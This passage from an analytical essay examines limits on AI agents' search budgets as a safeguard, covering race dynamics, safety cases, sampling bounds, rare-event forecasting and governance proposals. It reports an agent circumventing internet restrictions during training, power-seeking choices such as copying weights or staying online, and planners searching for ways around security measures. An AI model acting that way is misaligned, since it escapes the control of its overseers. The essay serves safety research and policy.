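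People who run open-weight models, which anyone can download, face no such limit. Ord thinks that high inference costs make open models less attractive and less dangerous, because users have to pay for the computation. The expense should deter casual users more than a government or a large company. He also notes that inference, unlike training, is easy to spread over many data centres, which makes it harder to monitor.

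A developer that caps a closed model's search budget may only lose customers to open models. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open models offered many of the best results on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark at low and moderate cost, while closed models mostly held the highest scores. A developer can more easily keep a unilateral cap on abilities that no open model has yet.

### From tools to agents

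The essayist Gwern makes a similar argument about human control in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Some people had proposed limiting AI systems to tools that work out a good action and leave a person to carry it out. Gwern expects agents to replace these tools because agents will be more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much you can speed up a process by improving one part of it. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI system can only double the overall speed. The better the system gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Gwern cites chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved, people increasingly lost games by interfering. The human players now mainly prepare openings.

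An agent can also improve its thinking by choosing what data to look at, which tools to use and how long to work on a question. Gwern gives a simple proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool AI, since it can choose to do nothing but answer. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to answer without taking other actions.

The same reasoning seems to apply to search budgets only if the planner stops before further search makes its results worse. Planners do not always do this. MuZero, for example, scored lower with very large searches.

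Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects that "the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial explanation: agents make business sense and users want them. This prediction has largely held, since companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision. The lack of supervision matters for weak search because a person who approves each important step would also catch some of the plans that a larger search finds. Companies that remove this person for speed lose that check at the same time as they raise the search budget.

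### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of how competition erodes safety. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins the race. Its project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster.

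Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between the two teams. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. To apply the model to weak search, let $s$ be how tightly a developer caps the search budget, where $s = 1$ is a cap that rules out dangerous plans and $s = 0$ is no cap.

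Suppose the teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same $s$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won with probability $1/n$ anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

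$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two developers, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each sets $s$ to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose both instead start at full safety ($s = 1$), where each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If the first developer loosens its cap, lowering its $s$ to 0.82, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67% and its expected payoff rises to 0.54, while the other's payoff falls to 0.33. The second developer's best reply is to lower its own $s$ to about 0.70. They continue until both reach 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of only 0.25. Both would be better off if they could bind themselves to the original cap.

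The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If enmity falls by half, both developers choose full safety. With the original enmity but five developers instead of two, $s$ drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Two developers also choose full safety if $\mu$ doubles, which makes skill matter more and loosening the cap matter less. We should therefore expect caps to last longer on tasks where extra search brings little.

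More information can make things worse. If the two developers in the first example know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the next team:

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. A leader who is far ahead can afford a tight cap, but one who is barely ahead cannot.

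Real competition is less extreme than in the model. Several companies can make money at once, and a developer can lower its budget again after raising it. On the other hand, the winner in the model loses everything in a disaster, whereas a real company might bear only part of the harm its agent does.

The model also assumes that risk grows steadily as a developer raises its cap. In the eight-step example, however, the risk is still only about 1% after a hundredfold increase in the budget, and then rises steeply. A developer who knew where the steep rise began would have good reason to stop before it, but one who didn't might take several apparently harmless increases as evidence that the next would be harmless too.

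### Forces that hold budgets down

Search costs money, and each further gain costs more. In an extreme case cited by Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about 3,000 dollars per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Customers will not pay that much for ordinary work.

We can work out where a profit-seeking customer would stop. Suppose a solved task is worth $V$ dollars, a token costs $k$ dollars, and the success rate follows the straight line that AISI found on its cyber tasks, gaining $c$ with each doubling of the token budget $T$. The best budget $T^*$ then satisfies

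$$kT^* = \frac{Vc}{\ln 2}.$$

On TerminalBench, the success rate rose by about 2.8 percentage points with each doubling of search, so the customer should spend a total of about 4% of the task's value, or $40 on a task worth $1,000. The price of a token does not affect this amount. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the customer still spends $40 and gets ten times as much search.

Under these assumptions, diminishing returns limit how much money a customer spends on search, but the amount of search still grows as fast as prices fall. It also grows in proportion to the task's value, so the most valuable tasks get the largest searches. The cost data fit this reasonably well. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or increased even though the price of a given score had fallen. The argument fails once performance levels off, because the customer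 then has no reason to search further, even if tokens are free.

Delay is a firmer limit for robots and other systems that have to respond quickly. It restricts the length of each run more than the number of runs, since a hundred runs in parallel take about as long as one. A company with enough chips can therefore consider more plans with little added delay.

Some of the growth in spending reflects larger tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks how the cost of agents has changed as they have become able to do longer tasks. Longer tasks involve more decisions, so a rising cost would not by itself show that developers had raised the limit on search for each decision.

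Comparing an agent's costs with a person's wages for the same job can show why the agent's costs have grown. If the ratio stays constant, the agent is probably doing more work, but if the ratio rises, it is spending more effort on the same work. As agents take on longer jobs, a developer could leave a cap per decision unchanged but would have to keep raising a cap per task.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

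Events in 2026 give some evidence that competition weakens voluntary limits. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The company had earlier promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the formula in which the leader's safety depends on its lead, and it means the promise gives little protection in a tight race.

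In September, by contrast, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and inference involving tools for its most capable models, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access during a training run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). For the systems it covers, a halt to tool-using inference is stricter than any cap on search. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

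So a leading developer can accept a costly limit while its rivals keep working, contrary to the simplest version of the race model. But OpenAI acted after its agents had visibly misbehaved. A search cap has to stay in place while nothing is going wrong, when the benefits of raising it are obvious and the danger is hypothetical, which makes its cost much harder to justify to customers and investors.

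Some executives have asked for limits that would apply to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

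It makes sense that the companies began with outside evaluators, because a company can admit them without falling far behind its rivals but loses ground if it slows down alone. Later in September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. None of these promises limits how much inference compute a customer may buy. Outside evaluators could still make such a limit easier to agree on, since each company would have some way to check that its rivals were complying.

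## When a limit on search can count as a safeguard

Even if a developer keeps a cap on search despite these pressures, other people still need good reasons to believe that the planner is safe below the cap. Those reasons need to be much stronger if the cap is the main thing preventing harm than if it backs up a planner that would probably behave well anyway.

### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a test that many capped planners would fail. An AI system fails if it would do something terrible once it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. Yudkowsky considers such a design faulty already, because only ignorance or weakness is holding the system back.

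Yudkowsky compares such a design to rocket software that would crash and blow up the engines if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would treat this as a serious bug even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years. A failure in an extreme case often points to a more general mistake. People are also bad at guessing what an advanced system cannot work out, so he does not want its safety to depend on such guesses.

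By this standard, a planner that searches for ways around its security measures is faulty even if everyone expects it to find none. Yudkowsky would prefer a planner that pauses whenever it gains an ability nobody has approved, or that sticks to the kinds of plans people have approved. A larger search budget would not lead such a planner to choose strange new plans.

Testers can run a small version of this test by adding a dangerous plan to a planner's candidates by hand. If the planner rejects that plan, the result covers only that one plan, and testers cannot add plans they haven't thought of.

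Because no real system knows everything, some limits on prediction hold however much compute it has. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow so quickly that detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. A plan that depends on what particular people will do next year may face a similar limit. But an agent needs less foresight if it can keep adjusting its plan, and some actions, such as copying a password, need hardly any.

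A better reply is that nobody has shown that a capable agent passes the test. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, think that developers will probably need fundamental research advances before they can argue convincingly that an advanced system would behave well even when it could do great harm. Developers who deploy agents before then have to rely on other precautions, and a measured limit on search can be one of them.

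The earlier agent chooses a dangerous plan in 1 case in 20 and succeeds in 1 attempt in 10. A cap on search that keeps the agent's chance of finding the plan at 1% lowers its chance of success from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000. But if a larger search budget also lets it find a version that succeeds half the time, its chance of success without the cap is 1 in 40. The other precautions therefore have to work even when the search is strong.

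Yudkowsky's account of the test allows for such limits as a second line of defence. In his example, designers first build an agent that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world. They then put its hardware in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, in case they got the agent wrong. A search cap could serve the same purpose. The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone should run an agent whose only safeguard is a limit of this kind.

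### Inability and control

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea from other industries to AI. The simplest case they describe is that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, which they call an inability argument.

To make this argument, the developer has a red team (people who act as attackers) list ways the system or its users could cause a catastrophe and design a safe substitute task for each. For example, if the worry is that the system could support itself on the internet and build up money, the team might test whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. The developer then trains the system on human demonstrations of the substitute tasks. If it still fails, this is evidence that it could not do the harmful tasks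 either. The developer must also argue that the system will not learn to do them later, and that the red team has thought of strategies about as well as real attackers would.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* reported in 2024 that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments. But a search cap alone cannot support an inability argument, because Clymer and colleagues require it to hold even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. A planner that is harmless with 10,000 samples and dangerous with 100 million does not meet this condition.

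The developer would instead have to argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the restrictions placed on it, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. For this argument to hold, the developer must keep the system's weights secure, since a thief could run the planner without the cap. Developers who publish their weights therefore cannot count a cap as a safeguard.

Training on demonstrations also doesn't measure how often a planner would find a plan by itself, which is what matters for weak search. If testers show a planner the eight-step plan often enough, it may propose the plan immediately, so they learn only whether it can carry the plan out. If it fails even after the demonstrations, the developer has an inability argument and hardly needs the search cap. If it succeeds, its safety depends on how rarely an ordinary search finds the plan.

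Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be very strong but will not last, because a system that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably already have some of the dangerous abilities. They expect control arguments to remain usable for longer, partly because a system might do work beyond human ability and still be unable to use enough compute searching for ways around its restrictions to outdo the red team. They admit it is unclear how far this argument extends.

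### What the cap has to cover

The cap on search should be in the software that runs the model and bills for it, where the agent can't change it. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in each request and limit how quickly customers can use them.

These limits are much too loose to keep a search weak. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, or about 43 million a day, and its highest allowed up to 10 million a minute. The fewest tokens any model has needed to finish AISI's 32-step network attack is 30 million, which a top-tier customer could use in about three minutes by running many copies at once. Providers set these limits to manage billing, share capacity and prevent abuse, and the limits restrict the speed of a search more than its total size.

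A cap on each model call is also too narrow. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, but a single run could use 30 million tokens in total, nearly 1,900 times as many. The cap has to cover everything the agent does on a task, including replanning and any copies it starts.

The sampling bound lets a developer work out how much search is acceptable over the life of a product. Suppose $C$ copies each make $M$ decisions and draw $N$ samples per decision, and each sample has probability $p$ of being a dangerous plan. To keep the chance of ever finding one below $\delta$, it is enough that

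$$C\,M\,N\,p \le \delta.$$

For the eight-step plan, $p$ is 1 in 100 million. If the developer accepts a 1% risk, all the copies together can draw a million samples. At 10,000 samples per decision, one agent would reach that total in 100 decisions. If 1,000 copies each make 1,000 decisions a day, they draw 3.65 trillion samples a year. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, the shortest dangerous plan would have to take at least 15 exact steps. The same cap on samples per decision therefore protects a small deployment much better than a widely used one.

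Even this total is misleading if the agent keeps notes between searches, because $p$ then rises from one search to the next. Operators should treat everything the agent does between two memory wipes as one long search and test the agent over that full length.

### How much testing a cap needs

If testers draw $N_{\text{test}}$ samples and find no dangerous plan, they can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/N_{\text{test}}$. If all copies of the product together will draw $N_{\text{total}}$ samples, the bound on the overall risk is

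$$N_{\text{total}}\,p < \frac{3\,N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{test}}}.$$

To bring this down to 1%, the testers must draw 300 times as many samples as all the copies will ever draw. This may be feasible for one robot arm whose testers have a fast simulator, but it isn't for a product with millions of users.

Testers can still get more from their compute budget by testing well above the cap. If a long run is at least as likely to find the plan as ten short ones, 30 clean runs at ten times the cap give about the same bound as 300 clean runs at the cap and use the same amount of compute. The long runs can also reveal an ability that appears only beyond a certain run length. On tasks where long runs stall, as they did on medical advice, testers also need many separate runs.

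How far above the cap to test depends on what could change before the next test. If a developer expects to double the cap and thinks customers might build scaffolds that search five times as efficiently, testing at ten times the cap covers both changes but leaves no margin.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. For a search cap, the developer should test again after raising the cap, changing the model's weights, or adding tools that could shorten a dangerous plan. Falling compute prices also matter if the cap is set in dollars or if customers pay for their own compute. Cheaper hardware uses up the safety margin slowly, but a better scaffold could use it up immediately.

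Clymer and colleagues also suggest expanding a deployment in stages. Developers could lengthen runs a little at a time, for instance, and notice misbehaviour becoming more common before it became dangerous. But this would give little warning if systems waited for a good opportunity and then misbehaved together.

### When a flat curve is misleading

AISI now tests models at several compute budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

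McFadyen and colleagues use only the last doubling of the token budget to judge whether a curve has plateaued. They count the curve as flat if that doubling added less than 0.3 percentage points, which is equivalent to a gain of less than about one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

This rule is reasonable for benchmark scores but poor for rare dangers. With 20,000 samples, the blind planner finds the eight-step plan only 0.02% of the time, barely more often than with 10,000, so its curve would count as flat. The curve would still count as flat at half a million samples, but the chance of success reaches 63% at 100 million, so testers who used the rule to choose a safe budget would have stopped far too early.

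A plateau can also have opposite causes. On AISI's 32-step exercise, the oldest and newest of the five models compared both levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the necessary skills, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, turn limits and poor handling of long runs can also make curves look flat.

Feedback can also move a plateau. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4's performance levelled off without feedback on whether its answers were right, but was still improving at the largest budget when the software provided that feedback. A user who can check answers well could therefore get past a plateau that testers measured without feedback. A plateau is more trustworthy if it appears with several search methods, with and without feedback, and in both long runs and many short ones.

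Testing easier versions of a dangerous task gives more information than waiting to see whether a system can do the task itself. Clymer and colleagues define a system's margin of safety as the gap in difficulty between what it can do and what would be dangerous. For the blind planner, testers could measure the search budgets at which it finds four-, five- and six-step abuses, then extrapolate to estimate the budget it would need for eight steps. The estimate will be far too high if a tool lets the planner do several of those steps at once.

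### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

For products with many users, testers have to estimate risks that are too rare to appear in their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for language models. A prompt that seems harmless may still produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, $p$. A large deployment will probably include prompts with a much higher $p$ than any in a small test, and these often account for most of the risk.

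Jones and colleagues convert each $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $\psi(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that when $n$ is large,

$$\psi(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the size of the deployment, and convert the result back into a probability.

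Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a $p$ of 1 in $10^6$, and the worst of 1,000 has a $p$ of 1 in $10^4$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies it will shrink by a third again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. A developer who had never seen a harmful answer could therefore forecast a $p$ of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

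The researchers tried the method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This improvement is valuable because low forecasts give developers false confidence.

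But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A single forecast of this kind can't justify a narrow safety margin.

Jones and colleagues also tested for power-seeking. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that tell a model its job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of which would increase the model's power, keep it online or copy its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of choosing that answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had pushed the chance above 50%. Forecasts of how many system prompts would push it above 50% were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average,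 compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does during a long task.

### Where extrapolation fails

These forecasts cover more prompts, not more compute per prompt. Jones and colleagues calculate the overall risk as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the middle term of the sampling bound with a different $p$ for each prompt. It describes what happens when more people use an agent with the same search budget. If each run gets longer, every $p_i$ may change, and the old line no longer applies.

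Testers could repeat the forecast at several run lengths and see how the trend line changes. But if an ability appears suddenly, the shorter runs may contain no successes to fit a trend to. On AISI's 32-step exercise, for instance, no run of 10 million tokens completed all the steps. AISI lists predicting performance in long runs from shorter ones as an open problem and is working on methods for it.

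The method also assumes that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test. Attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable agent. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They think the line could extend to billions of prompts but had no affordable way to check.

Measuring a very small $p$ is expensive as well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the cost. The researchers steer a model towards harmful answers, then give each one less weight to correct for the steering. Testers could do the same with the eight-step planner by making it choose each right step half the time instead of a tenth of the time. It would then propose the plan once in 256 draws, and each time would count as

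$$\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^8 = 0.00000256$$

of an ordinary one. This gives the correct $p$ of 1 in 100 million after a few thousand draws. However, it only works for plans that the testers already know how to steer towards.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using more precise estimates of rare events as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Its experiments estimate only how often one particular token is a model's top choice, an event far simpler than a plan to gain power.

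### Current rules and proposals

Most existing rules don't limit search, and the main thresholds don't count it. Ansari found that Britain's emerging code for advanced AI, like the EU AI Act and the now revoked US executive order, bases duties on training compute but not on inference compute. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, around a third of the EU threshold, but matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

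Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that once a model comes under the EU's rules for the most advanced systems, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires its developer to account for inference compute. The EU's AI Office can also apply these rules to a model because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold. Ord says that California's law, SB 53, would not allow such an exception. He suggests testing models with large inference budgets. He also considers a lower training threshold, such as $10^{24}$ operations, for models trained to use a lot of inference, though this would make the rule less clear.

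Developers' safety frameworks mostly concern dangerous capabilities, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) follows them. Its sketch of a safety case divides the claim that a system is harmless into several capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system has crossed none of them. That evidence means little unless the developer also says how much compute the system had in the tests.

*Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (Brown, ICML 2026) proposes updating these frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. A developer could then make the cap part of its commitment, for example by promising to sell no more than a tenth of the compute budget at which the model last passed its tests.

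Caparelli Piochi made a more detailed proposal at the same conference. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call and back this up with signed specifications and logs that auditors could check. They would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For high-risk uses, they would also keep the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors on request. Caparelli Piochi argues that these measures don't require a research breakthrough and that the EU could add them to the code of practice.

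The proposal would close much of the gap between testing and use, but it has two weaknesses as a safeguard based on weak search. It limits only individual calls, and one agent task can take hundreds of them, as Caparelli Piochi notes. Testing at the cap also shows little about the safety margin above it. Declaring a total for each task and testing at a multiple of that total would easily fix both weaknesses. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would only require developers to disclose the information in the model's documentation.

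In a taxonomy published in September 2026, Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. He found that providers already sell the basic technology for fifteen of them, including token counting and rate limits. He also rated each one against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by four roles, such as user or provider, and three levels of ability. Rate limits were adequate against two kinds, partly effective against four and irrelevant to the other six. The ratings of the technology's readiness are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the twenty and gave the same rating for five.

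None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state, or a dishonest company, could lie about how much search it allows. Special hardware can certify what code it is running, which could include the code that enforces a cap. Ansari thinks providers need two or three years to adapt it for this. Cryptographic proofs that a large model ran as claimed need roughly five to ten years of research. For now, an honest provider can limit its customers' search, but outsiders must inspect its logs or take its word that it limits its own search.
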